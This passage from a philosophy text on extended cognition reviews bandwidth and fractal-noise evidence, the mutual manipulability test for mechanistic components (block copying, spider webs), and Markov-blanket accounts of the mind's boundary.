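Researchers could measure this as the information, in bits per second, that one part's present state provides about another part's next state, beyond what the second part's own past provides. They could then draw the parts as a network, label each link with its rate, and look for the division that cuts links with the lowest total rate. Rupert thinks network methods are promising. He also mentions phi, a measure of unity from a theory of consciousness called integrated information theory, as a possible rival to his own account.

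Any such measurement has to be taken over a period of time. Suppose Otto takes in 20 bits a second while he reads his notebook, for five seconds at a time, 30 times a day. While he is reading, the link carries 20 bits a second, probably far less than passes between parts of his brain. Over the whole day it carries 3,000 bits in 86,400 seconds, or about 0.03 bits a second. The connection is weak by either measure, and much weaker by the daily average. Both measures give little weight to the notebook's best claim to being part of his mind, which is that he has relied on it for years.

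A bandwidth test can also divide what most people regard as one mind. Clark asked how Rupert's criteria would fare if the brain consisted of modules, mechanisms that work in isolation and pass on only their results. Rupert replies that his probabilities don't require mechanisms to interact. Pat's gifts to a charity can be correlated with Terry's without either affecting the other, and someone's visual system can reliably contribute whenever her speech mechanisms do. But a bandwidth test does depend on interaction. It would count a strongly modular brain as several systems, because modules that exchange only results are like departments that send reports to the dean.

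Tight connection isn't enough either, as Adams and Maher conceded with their bungee jumper. Another of their examples is the governor on James Watt's steam engine. When the engine speeds up, a pair of weights spins faster and swings outwards, which closes a valve and slows the engine down. The weights and the valve are very closely connected, yet the weights are not part of the valve, and few people would say that the governor thinks.

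### Two equations, one system?

Haugeland's road affected his steering, but his steering only changed which stretch of road he could see. The governor and the engine each affect the other all the time, and philosophers call this continuous reciprocal causation. If x is the state of the engine and y the state of the governor, then

dx/dt = f(x, y)

dy/dt = g(x, y),

which means that how fast each one changes depends on the state of both.

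A computer game shows why some people infer a single system from such equations. Nie, Dotov and Chemero (2011), in *Readiness-to-hand, extended cognition, and multifractality*, give the rule for a game in which the player uses a mouse to herd a dot towards the centre of a screen. The dot runs away from the pointer:

tₙ₊₁ = tₙ + a(tₙ − pₙ₊₁) + noise,

where t is the position of the dot, p is the position of the pointer, n counts the frames on the screen and a is a number that the experimenters choose. Ignore the noise, measure sideways from the centre and let a be 0.1. If the dot is 10 mm to the right and the pointer sits at the centre, the dot moves to 11 mm, then 12.1, and eventually off the screen. Now suppose that the player always puts the pointer on the same side as the dot and three times as far out, so that pₙ₊₁ = 3tₙ. The pointer goes to 30 mm, and the dot moves to 10 + 0.1 × (10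 − 30) = 8 mm, then to 6.4 and 5.1, and so on towards the centre.

Neither rule alone keeps the dot near the centre, so we have to work with both at once to predict that it will settle there. This makes it natural to treat player and game as one system, though treating them as two systems, each getting its input from the other, gives exactly the same predictions. Foxes and rabbits also control one another's numbers in this way, and the ecological system they form has no mind.

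Kirchhoff (2017), in *From mutual manipulation to cognitive extension*, argues that continuous reciprocal causation in dynamical systems is a form of constitution, so causes can, in the right circumstances, be parts of cognition. He uses this to support mutual manipulability, the experimental test for parts. If he is right, we can't object that the mouse is merely a cause. We would still have to specify the right circumstances in a way that excludes the foxes and rabbits.

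### A mouse that misbehaves

Some researchers have tried to detect a unified system from the way its behaviour fluctuates. Dotov, Nie and Chemero (2010), in *A Demonstration of the Transition from Ready-to-Hand to Unready-to-Hand*, took their hypothesis from the philosopher Martin Heidegger, who held that someone hammering smoothly does not notice the hammer until something goes wrong. Six students at the University of Connecticut played the herding game in six one-minute trials while counting backwards aloud in threes. About halfway through each trial, the pointer jumped around at random near its proper position for three seconds. A marker on the student's hand recorded its movement.

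The statistic measures whether small variations in the movement are related to variations much earlier. Meacham and Prado Casanova (2018), in *The Over-Extended Mind?*, give the example of walking, where the length of one stride is related to the length of strides many paces before. Dotov and colleagues added up the hand's accelerations into a running total and cut this series into short windows. They fitted a straight line to each window, measured how far the series strayed from the line, and then repeated this with longer windows. If F(n) is the typical straying in windows of length n, then

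F(n) ∝ n^α.

White noise, in which successive variations are unrelated, has an α of 0.5, so the straying doubles when the windows are four times as long. Pink noise, in which variations on short and long timescales are related, has an α of 1, so the straying doubles when the windows are twice as long.

Dotov and colleagues took pink noise as a sign of interaction-dominant dynamics, in which processes keep altering one another, rather than component-dominant dynamics, in which separate parts do fixed jobs. They predicted that the hand on the mouse would show pink noise while the mouse worked and lose it when the mouse malfunctioned. The loss was only partial, as α was significantly lower during the disturbance than before or after it but still just above the level of white noise. They concluded that the mouse had been part of a system that included the player, and that the disturbance had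 turned it into a problem for the player to solve. In a second experiment, with nine people in the analysis, the counting slowed during a six-second disturbance and then recovered.

Someone who thinks the mouse is only a tool would also expect the counting to slow, because using a faulty tool takes attention. The drop in α also has a simple explanation. The experimenters disturbed the pointer by adding random numbers to its position, and a player who tried to correct what she saw would make more random movements, whether or not the mouse had ever been part of her mind.

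Pink noise does not show that a system is interaction-dominant either. Nie and colleagues, the same three researchers, concede that component-dominant systems can also produce it. They reanalysed the 2010 data for multifractality, which they regard as better evidence. In a multifractal signal, small and large fluctuations follow different exponents. The spread of exponents averaged 0.236 before the disturbance, 0.202 during it and 0.199 afterwards, a statistically significant effect (F(2, 10) = 4.22, p < .05).

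They had expected the spread to narrow, but not to stay narrow after the mouse was working again. They suggest that the disturbance had tired the players. But if a narrow spread means that the mouse is less a part of the system, then the mouse stayed less a part of it for the rest of the trial, although α had already recovered. The two statistics give conflicting results for those seconds, and we have no independent way to decide which to trust.

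Dotov, Nie and colleagues (2017) used a stronger disturbance in *Cognitive and movement measures reflect the transition to presence-at-hand*. Players performed worse during the disturbance but remembered more features irrelevant to the task, and a second experiment replicated both results. Measures of multifractality again fell. These results strengthen the evidence that a faulty tool affects attention and movement, but not the inference from those effects to what belongs to the mind.

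### Finding a doorway with a rod

Favela, Amon and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical Evidence for Extended Cognitive Systems*, asked people to stand 76 cm from a doorway between 40 and 75 cm wide and say whether they could walk through it without turning their shoulders. They judged this by sight, blindfolded with a wooden rod, and blindfolded with the Enactive Torch, a hand-held device that vibrates more strongly on the wrist the closer a surface is. An earlier analysis had found that the narrowest width people judged passable was about the same with all three methods. The 2021 analysis covered the side-to-side hand movements of 19 of the 27 participants.

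Favela and colleagues used a scale on which 0.5 is white noise, 1 is pink noise and 1.5 is brown noise, a drift in which each position depends on the one before. The average was 1.29 with the rod and 1.27 with the torch, and it did not vary reliably with doorway width or practice. Movements with the torch were more varied and less repetitive. Because healthy single systems such as the heart show similar patterns, the researchers concluded that a person with a rod or a torch can be an extended cognitive system.

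This is hard to establish from the study by Favela and colleagues because they analysed movement only when participants had a tool in hand. Nobody knows whether an empty hand sweeping from side to side would have given the same figures, though it might well have. Nie and colleagues mention an argument that the weight of a limb makes its movements similar over short intervals, while the limits on its reach make it turn back over longer ones, whatever the person is doing. Favela and colleagues also did not record eye movements, and relied on other people's studies for the comparison with sight. No tool failed during their study, so they could not test whether the pattern drops when one does. They say that their results do not settle which theory of cognition is right, and that researchers who locate cognition in the brain could explain tool use by the brain's representation of the tool.

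Some critics share the researchers' interest in bodies and environments but think the statistic cannot show when a tool joins or leaves a system. In *Bee-ing In the World*, by Sanches de Oliveira, Riehm and Annand, ten students wore virtual-reality headsets and tried to keep their gaze on a buzzing bee, which became invisible after 12 seconds. For a while they could still locate it by its buzz, but then the buzz stopped giving its direction. The exponent, calculated from the angle between the student's gaze and the bee, averaged about 0.33 when students could see and hear the bee, 0.53 when they could only hear it and 0.68 when the sound gave no direction.

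Taking information away raised the exponent, whereas disturbing the mouse had lowered it. One study measured hand movement and the other measured error in the task, and Sanches de Oliveira and colleagues argue that the choice of measure largely decides what a researcher will find. They also think that a faulty mouse changes the interaction without removing anything from it, because the user is still fully engaged with the mouse, moving it to find out what is wrong.

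Meacham and Prado Casanova nonetheless write that "pink noise designates a unified system of parts", though they acknowledge that researchers dispute this. They describe an interaction-dominant system as one in which nobody can assign the parts separate roles. The mouse is an awkward example because it did have a separate role, which was to pass the position of the hand to the computer. The experimenters could disturb exactly that link because they knew what it did.

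Researchers also apply these measures to opponents. In *Multifractality in Antagonistic Couplings*, Farrokh, Kelty-Stephen and colleagues tracked 20 amateur players of futsal, a form of indoor football, in contests between one attacker and one defender, and used multifractality to model how the pair interacted. If a high value showed that two things formed one mind, an attacker and a defender could share a mind while trying to outwit each other.

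The mouse experiments would be more informative with a control condition in which the dot the player is trying to control jumped at random, while the pointer she controls it with worked normally. If α fell as far as it does when the pointer jumps, it would measure how erratic the player's surroundings were. If α fell only when the pointer jumped, it would at least distinguish what people act with from what they act on.

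## Boundaries set by experimental intervention

The mouse experiments disturbed a tool and recorded the effect on its user. Neuroscientists who want to know whether certain brain cells help perform a task usually experiment in both directions, changing what an animal senses or does to see how the cells respond, and changing the cells' activity to see how the animal's performance changes. In the 1960s, Vernon Mountcastle and his colleagues applied vibrations to monkeys' skin and found cells in the brain's touch area that fired in time with them. This alone did not show that monkeys use those cells to tell vibrations apart. In 1998, Ranulfo Romo's group trained monkeys to report which of two vibrations was faster, then replaced one vibration with electrical pulses applied directly to the cells. The monkeys did as well as before. Together, the two results are strong evidence that the cells are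 part of how monkeys compare vibrations.

Philosophers call this type of explanation mechanistic. It accounts for what something does by describing its working parts, or components, and how they act together, as when we explain how a heart pumps blood by describing its valves, chambers and muscle. The philosopher Carl Craver turned the two-way experiments into a test for components, which he called mutual manipulability, and Kaplan (2012), in *How to demarcate the boundaries of cognition*, proposed using it to settle the dispute over extended cognition. Let φ be the state of a possible component and ψ what the whole system does. The test has two conditions:

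M1: when an ideal intervention sets φ to φ₁, ψ takes the value f(φ₁).

M2: when an ideal intervention sets ψ to ψ₁, φ takes the value f(ψ₁).

The f means only that one value depends on the other, and the dependence may be probabilistic. In words, changing the part changes what the whole does, and setting the whole to work changes the part. An intervention on either the part or the whole is ideal if it affects the other only through the one it targets. A drug that silenced the touch cells but also made the monkeys drowsy would not be ideal, because drowsiness alone could impair their judgements.

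Suppose someone working out 343 × 822 on paper has multiplied 3 by 8 and carried the 2. If an experimenter changes the 2 to a 5 while she looks away, her answer will be 284,946 instead of 281,946, so the carried figure meets M1. It also meets M2, because asking her to do the multiplication leads her to write the figure.

Kaplan favors the test because it assumes nothing about what thinking is. By contrast, Adams and Aizawa's mark of the cognitive needs a theory of non-derived content that nobody has, and the parity principle needs agreement on how finely to describe the functions being compared. Biologists already use two-way experiments on cells and organs, so neither side in the dispute has a special reason to distrust them. These experiments could also distinguish parts from mere influences, a distinction Adams and Aizawa complain is being missed.

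### Parts and background conditions

Gravity affects every arm movement. In a 1993 experiment, Fisk, Lackner and DiZio taught people to reach for targets under normal gravity and then had them reach under about twice and about half that force. Their hand paths and accuracy changed. Gravity therefore meets M1 but not M2, because reaching has no detectable effect on gravity. Kaplan concludes that gravity is a background condition.

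Blood flow in the brain has the opposite pattern. It rises in a region that becomes more active, which is why brain scanners can use it to find active regions, so it meets M2. But the rise comes slightly after the activity, and Kaplan argues that preventing only this late rise would leave the activity and the person's performance unchanged. The lungs are harder to classify. Cutting off the oxygen they supply stops someone from recognising objects, but making them work harder does not change what she recognises, so Kaplan says that they only partly satisfy M1.

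Krickel's *Extended Cognition, The New Mechanists' Mutual Manipulability Criterion* uses an example of Craver's to explain how the heart might seem to meet both conditions. Stopping someone's heart would stop her completing a list of half-finished words, and a stressful enough list might make her heart beat faster. Hewitson, Kaplan and Sutton suggested in 2018 that we also look at how specific the effects are. Nobody can adjust a person's heartbeat to make her complete a word in a particular way, whereas changing a carried 2 to a 5 produces a particular wrong answer.

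Kaplan says that the test gives only a sufficient condition, so something that fails it might still be a component. Failing M2 therefore can't justify excluding gravity, yet that is his reason for excluding it. He excludes the wall that a gecko climbs from the gripping mechanism for the same reason: the gecko grips some surfaces harder than others, but climbing leaves the wall unchanged. Baumgartner and Wilutzky, in *Is it possible to experimentally determine the extension of cognition?*, read Craver as making the conditions necessary as well as sufficient. They point out that a merely sufficient test would favour extension, since failing it could never count against extension.

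The test draws a boundary only if its conditions are necessary. Treating them as necessary usefully excludes the telephone directory, because looking up a number doesn't alter the directory, but it also makes Otto's notebook harder to include. Kaplan notes that a changed entry would send Otto to the wrong street, which satisfies M1. For M2, he expects that giving Otto memory tasks would lead him to add and change entries. That would happen when Otto learns something new, but on the day of the exhibition he only reads the notebook, and the entry is the same afterwards. Inga's recall activates cells in her brain and may alter the memory itself. Otto's notebook meets M2 on that day only if opening it at the right page counts as the relevant change. Kaplan calls his verdict on Otto provisional because it rests on a thought experiment.

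### Copying coloured blocks

In the experiment that both sides discuss most, Dana Ballard, Mary Hayhoe and Jeff Pelz in 1995 sat people in front of a screen with three areas. People had to copy a pattern of coloured blocks shown in the model area by using a mouse to drag loose blocks from the resource area into the workspace. They were told to work as quickly and accurately as possible, while a device tracked where they were looking.

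People typically looked at the model, picked up a block, looked at the model again and then dropped the block into the workspace. They seem to have remembered only the block's colour after the first look and only its position after the second. They did this most at the beginning, when they had the most blocks left to copy. Someone copying one block at a time might have been expected to memorise its colour and position together in a single look, and someone who used her working memory to the full would have had to look at the model only four times.

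In a control experiment, people did the same task while keeping their eyes on the centre of the screen. They could still see the model and finish the copy, but took about three times as long. Other versions made the pattern more complicated, hid the model after a while or moved it further from the loose blocks. According to Baumgartner and Wilutzky, each added difficulty made people slower and less accurate.

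Kaplan argues that the eye movements meet both conditions, because giving people the task produces the repeated looks, and preventing the looks changes how well they do the task. The recordings are good evidence that people look again to avoid having to remember. The threefold slowing is harder to interpret, because keeping one's eyes still during a task that invites looking around takes effort, which may have slowed people down whatever the eye movements contributed. If so, the intervention was not quite ideal. Researchers could estimate how much the effort slows people down by having them keep their eyes still while building a pattern they already know by heart.

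The eyes are part of the body, so this result would extend thinking beyond the brain but not beyond the person. Of the things on the screen, which is outside the person, a defender of extended cognition would most like to include the pattern in the model area, because it does the job that memory would otherwise do. The pattern meets M1, since changing it changes the copy, but it fails M2, because copying doesn't change the pattern. The half-built copy in the workspace meets both conditions, so the test, applied strictly, includes it in the mechanism and leaves out the pattern.

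### Fish and spiders

The test applies to any mechanism, cognitive or not. Bluefin tuna swim up to seven times faster than estimates based on their muscle power allow, and Kaplan, following Clark, suggests that they gain speed by controlling vortices, or swirls of water, around their bodies. To test M2, researchers have used lasers and high-speed cameras to watch the vortices that swimming fish make. Black surfperch shed rings of water that push them forward, while bluegill sunfish shed them sideways to little effect. To test M1, another team put fish among artificial vortices, and the fish kept up their pace with less muscle activity. These findings don't fit together perfectly, because the fish made the vortices in the M2 studies but not in the M1 study. Ocean currents fail M2, because a tuna can't change them by swimming.

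Japyassú and Laland (2017), in *Extended spider cognition*, apply the test to animals that build part of their surroundings. Web-building spiders find prey by feeling the threads vibrate. When experimenters shifted a web's supports to tighten the threads in one area, the spiders responded faster to vibrations from that area. Spiders also adjust the tension themselves. Hungry spiders tighten their threads and then respond promptly to small fruit flies that they would usually notice less, and spiders that received prey only on the horizontal threads learned to pull harder on those. Japyassú and Laland conclude that a spider's attention extends into its web.

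They say the same about building the web. A spider uses the threads it has already laid to decide where to attach the next one, and if experimenters remove some of them, it may switch to other cues. Interfering with the spider's nervous system also alters the web. Brain lesions make webs smaller and rounder, caffeine distorts them, and LSD makes them unusually regular. Japyassú and Laland imagine a spider that makes the same movements without leaving any silk. It would have to remember its whole path to avoid going over the same place twice, whereas a real spider can feel the threads it has left.

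The spider experiments are better evidence about things outside the body than anything we have on Otto, because researchers actually intervened in both directions. But Japyassú and Laland use a looser version of the test, on which two things belong to one system if each can alter the other's state. Krickel shows that this is too loose, since tiredness makes people sleep and sleep reduces tiredness, yet neither is part of the other. The looser test omits Craver's further requirement that a component fall within the space and time that the phenomenon occupies, and Krickel accuses Kaplan of omitting it too.

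Japyassú and Laland exclude prey because a change in the spider's brain does not instantly change how many insects are around. That is true of the number of insects, but not of a fly caught in the web. The fly's struggles guide the spider's attack, and the attack changes how the fly struggles. Craver's further requirement does not exclude the fly either, since it struggles in the web during the hunt. The sensory hairs on the spider's legs, however, fail the test because the spider can't adjust them. It is hard to accept a boundary of the spider's mind that includes the fly and the silk but leaves out the spider's sense organs.

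Japyassú and Laland also appeal to brain size. Spiders of the genus *Argyrodes* steal food from other spiders' webs and have lost the ability to build their own. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy for an animal so small, so if web-building had needed much of it, we might expect these spiders to have lost some. But their brains are no smaller for their size than those of web-building spiders. Japyassú and Laland say this is what we should expect if much of the cognitive processing happens in the web. However, we should also expect it on the embedded hypothesis, because a brain that depends heavily on the web as a prop needs less tissue of its own.

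### Acting on a whole without acting on its parts

Baumgartner and Wilutzky argue that M2 requires something impossible. Suppose that copying blocks consists of brain activity and eye movements. Nothing can then change the copying without changing at least one of these, just as a choir can't get louder unless some of its singers do. An ideal intervention on the copying would have to affect the eye movements only by way of the copying. But a whole does not cause its own parts, so an experimenter who changes both must affect them by separate routes. James Woodward, whose theory of causation Craver relied on, calls interventions that work this way fat-handed.

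If this is right, nothing ever meets M2. Brain cells fail it along with eye movements and notebooks, so a strict reading of the test implies that thinking has no parts anywhere. Baumgartner and Wilutzky therefore rewrite both conditions using Woodward's later account, which allows an intervention to act on a thing and on whatever makes it up at the same time.

But to apply the rewritten test, we must already know what the components are. Holding someone's gaze still is a permissible fat-handed intervention on copying only if eye movements are a component of copying. Defenders of extension will say they are, while opponents will say that stopping the eyes is an ordinary cause that slows the copying down. Baumgartner and Wilutzky add that the data would look the same if the copying and the eye movements were separate effects of shared causes. They conclude that experiments can show that something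 is not a component, by changing it and the phenomenon independently, but can never establish that it is one.

Baumgartner and Wilutzky think broader considerations must settle whether eye movements are part of copying or merely share causes with it, but these considerations conflict. The first view lets us explain why nobody manages to change one without the other, while the second requires us to posit fewer kinds of relation. They expect each side to prefer the considerations that suit it.

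In 2021, Craver, Stuart Glennan and Mark Povich answered the objection by restating the test. They identify a phenomenon by the input that starts it and the output that ends it, and define a component as something that lies causally between them:

ψ_in → φ → ψ_out

To test M2, an experimenter supplies the input and checks whether the possible component changes while the normal output occurs. To test M1, she changes the component and checks the output. Gillett, Whyte and colleagues (2022), in *Defending the use of the mutual manipulability criterion*, apply this to the block-copying task. The input is the instructions, the starting layout and the signal to begin, and the output is how well people copy. Eye-tracking recorded what happened in between, and making people hold their gaze fixed changed it. Neither experiment acted on copying as a whole, so neither was fat-handed.

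This seems to be a good answer because it describes what experimenters do. They set "copying" to a value only by giving people something to copy. Krickel reaches a similar position by dividing an activity into phases, so that an earlier phase affects the component, which then affects a later phase. The restated test also still excludes gravity, because the signal to begin does not alter it.

However, it changes what the dispute is about. Components are now causes that lie between two endpoints, so whether a cause is part of a process or only influences it depends on whether it lies between them. Someone who thinks that some causes are also parts, as Kirchhoff does of reciprocal causes, can welcome this. Adams and Aizawa will want to know what justifies the choice of endpoints.

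### Arm movements pass too

People copying blocks also move their arms. If an experimenter holds their arms still, they can't copy, and if she gives them a different pattern, their arms move differently. Nudging someone's arm also has a specific effect, which is to put a block in a particular wrong place. Both the arm movements and the computer mouse lie between input and output. By the same reasoning, lips are part of the mechanism of speech, and legs are part of the mechanism by which Otto finds the museum. Krickel calls this the challenge of trivial extendedness. Nobody in the dispute wants to say that minds extend because people have to move to get things done.

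Krickel starts from the fact that psychologists usually study a task to learn about a general ability. The block task is one way of testing working memory, which she defines as the ability to recall information shortly after receiving it. Psychologists can test the same ability with many tasks that differ in their materials and in how people answer. Krickel proposes that a component is cognitive only if it belongs to the mechanism however researchers test the ability. Arm movements don't meet this condition, because people could say where each block should go and let a computer place it. She counts them as part of the "constitutive background", the parts of the behaviour that are not parts of the ability.

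The table gives the results for several cases, with the two original conditions treated as necessary.

| Possible component | Does changing it change the performance? | Does the performance change it? | Does it matter however researchers test the ability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity, in reaching | Yes | No | Already excluded |
| The model pattern, in copying | Yes | No | Already excluded |
| Arm movements, in copying | Yes | Yes | No |
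| Eye movements, in copying | Yes | Yes | No, for working memory |
| Otto's notebook | Yes | When he writes in it, doubtful when he only reads | Yes, for people like Otto |
| Web threads, in noticing prey | Yes | Yes | Nobody has tested this |

Gillett and colleagues think that eye movements plausibly meet Krickel's condition, as they are more deeply linked to the ability than arm movements. Krickel leaves the question open, because blindfolded people might or might not manage to copy a pattern by touch. But if the ability is working memory as she defines it, eye movements probably don't meet the condition. Psychologists often test working memory by reading out digits and asking people to repeat them, which works over the telephone and with people who are blind. Eye movements are more likely to meet the condition if we define the ability more narrowly, as copying a pattern that one can see.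 Every test then involves vision, though people could perhaps copy a small enough pattern after a single glance.

Two further features of Krickel's account help Otto's notebook meet her condition. She counts only successful performances as exercises of an ability, and she applies the condition separately to different types of subject, so a memory chip in someone's brain doesn't fail it just because other people have no chip. Otto would succeed only with the notebook, whether we asked him for the museum's address in speech or in writing or followed him to see where he goes, so the notebook meets the condition for people like him. But a calculator would also meet it for anyone who can't multiply without one. To avoid this, we would have to specify types of people without mentioning which tools they depend on. Otto would then be grouped with everyone else who has a memory, and the notebook would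 fail the condition because most of them manage without one.

Whether webs count as part of a spider's cognition also depends on which ability is being tested. If the ability is building webs, threads will matter in every test, but only because the ability is defined by its product. If the ability is attending to places where prey is likely, researchers could take a spider off its web and vibrate a surface beneath its legs. If the spider still favoured the side where it had caught prey, this would show that threads are part of just one way of exercising the ability. If it stopped doing so, this would support Japyassú and Laland's view, though the spider might simply be disturbed by losing its web.

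Krickel's own best candidate is gesture. People gesture on the telephone and in the dark, they gesture more when a problem is harder, and they do worse on spatial problems when they aren't allowed to gesture. She suggests that gestures may be part of solving spatial problems, though not of every kind of thinking. To establish this, researchers would have to find gestures in every way of testing the ability, and a single successful test without them would rule them out. People who aren't allowed to gesture still solve some problems, but Krickel could reply that forbidding gestures interferes with the ability rather than testing it in another way. She accepts that the same heavy burden of proof applies to claims that a particular brain region is part of an ability.

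### Choosing what to explain

Anyone who uses the test must first say what the whole does. Baumgartner and Wilutzky think Kaplan therefore has the procedure backwards. As they read Craver, the definition of the phenomenon already gives its boundaries, and the test identifies which things inside them are components.

In the block experiment, this choice determines whether the eye movements lie between input and output. They do if the phenomenon starts with the signal to begin and ends with a finished copy. An opponent of extension can instead treat the task as a series of short episodes. In each one, light reaches the eye, the person works out what to do next, and her eyes or hand start to move. Each eye movement is then the output of one episode and helps to supply the input of the next, so it does not lie between the input and output of any episode. Both descriptions fit the recordings and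 the threefold slowing. Similarly, the carried 2 lies in the middle of a multiplication, but it is the output of one step and an input to the next.

Psychologists may have reasons to prefer one description. The short episodes leave out the pattern that Ballard, Hayhoe and Pelz discovered, in which a look for the colour precedes a look for the position, and this pattern makes sense only within the whole task. But one can study a whole task without calling all of it thinking. Smart (2022), in *Toward a Mechanistic Account of Extended Cognition*, lists among the problems for mechanistic accounts the question of whether we are explaining what the person does or what a larger system that includes the person does. If we are explaining how a person finds the museum, her notebook may be part of the explanation while remaining outside her, but if we are explaining what the person and notebook do together,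 the notebook is part of the system from the start.

Smart also stresses that a mechanism is cognitive only if what it explains is cognitive. The vortices that tuna use to swim faster pass the test, but they aren't part of a cognitive mechanism, because they help explain swimming, which isn't cognitive. Kaplan says that we can use the test without first settling what cognition is. That is true for finding a mechanism's components, but not for deciding whether they are parts of a mind.

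Krickel tries to get round this by starting with activities that everyone accepts as cognitive, such as copying a pattern or doing a sum. But an activity that involves thinking may also involve things that aren't thinking, as her own example of arm movements shows. Kaplan discusses a theory of reaching on which the brain specifies where the hand should end up and the springiness of the muscles determines much of its path. If the theory is right, muscle stiffness passes the test, because changing the stiffness alters the reach and reaching engages the muscles. An opponent of extension can accept this and say that muscles are part of how people reach, but that only the brain works out where to reach. Adams and Aizawa could likewise grant that written figures are components of doing long multiplication on paper, but deny that they are part of the thinking.

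The time someone takes to finish a copy doesn't settle the matter, because it reflects her thinking, her movements and her effort together. Researchers could get closer to her thinking by stopping the task at unpredictable moments, blanking the screen and asking which block she was about to place and where. If people who weren't allowed to move their eyes remembered more about the model than people who could look freely, this would show that looking reduces how much people need to remember. We would then know how people divide the task between memory and eye movements, but we would still have to decide whether to count both as thinking.

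## Boundaries set by statistical independence (Markov blankets)

Anyone who looks for the parts of a process by experiment must first say what the process is, and that choice may already settle where its boundary lies. Some philosophers have looked to statistics for a boundary instead, using a concept that the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in 1988. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside. Once we know the state of the blanket, learning about the outside tells us nothing more about the inside, and learning about the inside tells us nothing more about the outside. In symbols,

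p(inside, outside | blanket) = p(inside | blanket) × p(outside | blanket),

where the upright line means "given".

Suppose that someone is copying figures from a page. The lamp affects how legible the page is, the page affects what her eye takes in, her eye affects what she remembers, and her memory affects what her hand writes:

lamp → page → eye → memory → hand.

Suppose she reads a figure correctly 90 per cent of the time under a bright lamp and 50 per cent of the time under a dim one. She remembers the right figure 90 per cent of the time if she read it correctly and 20 per cent of the time if she misread it. If we know only that the lamp is bright, the chance that she remembers the right figure is 83 per cent, compared with 55 per cent if it is dim. But if we know that she read the figure correctly, the chance is 90 per cent whatever the lamp was like. If bright and dim lamps are equally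 common, 64 per cent of her correct readings happen under a bright one. The chance that a correct reading goes with both a bright lamp and a correct memory is then 0.9 × 0.64, or about 0.58, as the formula requires. The blanket of her memory must include her hand as well as what she saw, because what she writes tells us more about what she remembers.

In a causal graph without loops, the blanket of a set of variables consists of their direct causes, their direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, explain why the other causes matter using a burglar alarm that goes off when something moves in the house or when the electricity supply surges. Movement and surges are independent, but if we know that the alarm went off and then learn that there was no surge, we can infer that something probably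 moved. The blanket of the movement therefore includes the surge, along with the alarm and the burglar or cat that might have caused the movement. It does not include phone calls from neighbours who hear the alarm, because these add no information about movement once we know whether the alarm went off.

In the copying example, nothing has two direct causes, so the blanket is whatever comes just before and just after the set we choose.

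| What we put inside | Its blanket | Where this would put thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Eye and hand | In the brain |
| Eye and memory | Page and hand | In the brain and the sense organs |
| Page, eye and memory | Lamp and hand | Partly outside the body |

All three rows satisfy the formula (the electricity supply, which affects the lamp, is outside in each). The formula gives a boundary for any set we pick, but no reason to pick one set over another. Facchin points out in *Extended predictive minds* that we can't ask where a graph's blanket is without first saying which variables the blanket should surround.

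### Why living things might have a special blanket

Some philosophers think biology supplies the missing reason. They rely on the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle, which starts from the fact that living things survive only by staying within a narrow range of their possible states. A human body, for example, stays near 36.5 °C. The less probable a sensation is for a particular kind of creature, the higher its surprisal, which is −ln p(s) for a sensation s. If someone's temperature is near 36.5 °C 90 per cent of the time and near 40 °C 0.1 per cent of the time, the surprisal is about 0.1 for the normal temperature and 6.9 for the fever.

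Organisms need to keep their average surprisal low, but they can't calculate it. As Ramstead, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2019), in *Multiscale integration*, explain, they would have to consider every way in which a sensation might have come about. What they can reduce is free energy,

F = −ln p(s) + D,

where D measures how far the organism's guess about the causes of its sensations is from the best guess that its model of the world allows. D is never negative, so free energy is never lower than surprisal. Perception reduces D by improving the guess. Action reduces the other term by changing the sensations, as when someone who feels cold puts on a coat. The "guess" need not be anything like a thought. A single-celled organism that simply moves towards food also fits the principle.

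Friston treats the boundary of a living thing as a Markov blanket, made up of sensory states, which the outside affects, and active states, which the outside does not affect directly. His standard example is the cell membrane, which the cell itself maintains. In his view, a candle flame has no blanket because the flow of gas destroys any pattern of interactions almost at once. We can formally define a blanket around any set of variables, but few sets keep themselves in existence by repeatedly returning to the same few states. If a mind is a system that does this, perhaps we can find its boundary by finding the system that does it best.

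### Around the brain, or out to the notebook

Jakob Hohwy uses this reasoning to defend internalism, the view that the mind lies within the brain. He argues that the mind begins at the receptors that deliver sensory signals and ends mainly in the spinal cord, where the brain sends predictions of how the body will feel as it moves. This resembles the top row of the table. Hohwy accepts that a person contains many blankets, and that which one we choose depends partly on what we want to explain. But he gives priority to the system that is best, in the long run, at returning to a limited set of states. For example, a hunter may stay alive by shooting a tiger, but the hunter and the gun do not last as a unit.

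However, his test does not clearly favour the brain. In passages that Facchin quotes, Hohwy says in one place that the nervous system does best and in another that the ordinary biological organism does, and these have different boundaries. The organism seems the better candidate, because a nervous system cannot keep itself at 36.5 °C without skin, blood and a liver.

Hohwy also argues that a mind behind a blanket knows the world only through the signals that reach it. If an evil demon or a computer simulation supplied the same signals, the person could not tell the difference. In *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, Clark (2017) accepts this but denies that it counts against extended cognition. An Otto in a simulated world would still rely on his simulated notebook for the address of the simulated museum. Clark seems right, because we cannot infer whether the notebook is part of Otto's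 thinking from the limits on what he can know about it.

Hohwy doubts that a notebook does anything to reduce prediction errors, which are mismatches between what the brain expects and what the senses deliver. Clark replies that some birds swallow stones, which grind food in their gizzards. The stones are inert but help keep the bird alive, and a notebook could similarly be an inert part of a system that reduces its prediction errors. The example shows that a part need not do what the whole does, but it doesn't show what a part must do to help with thinking, because the stones help with digestion.

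Hohwy also objects that the notebook would be both part of Otto's mind and something his mind represents. There would then be two overlapping agents, Otto and Otto-with-notebook, instead of one. Clark compares the notebook to a pair of spectacles. While someone is wearing them, they help determine what she can detect, but if she mislays them, they become another object she has to look for. He concludes that a single agent can have different boundaries at different times. A caterpillar and the butterfly it becomes eat different food and move differently, but we consider them the same animal. We can think of the animal as a process that rebuilds its own boundary, and Clark thinks people do the same when they learn to use new tools.

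The caterpillar shows that an agent can survive a change of boundary, but not that a person's boundary ever expands to include a notebook. Clark himself says that blankets can't settle this kind of question. He describes experiments by Havas and colleagues, who used Botox to stiffen people's faces and found that they then read emotional sentences, such as one about a friend going into hospital, more slowly. Neal and Chartrand found the reverse when they used a gel to strengthen the feedback from people's facial muscles. Someone can accept both results and still ask whether a frown is part of understanding the sentence or an input to it. Clark says that asking whether the frown lies inside or outside the mind's blanket brings us no closer to an answer. He thinks the choice among blankets depends on what we are trying to explain.

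### Perception and action as the mind's edge

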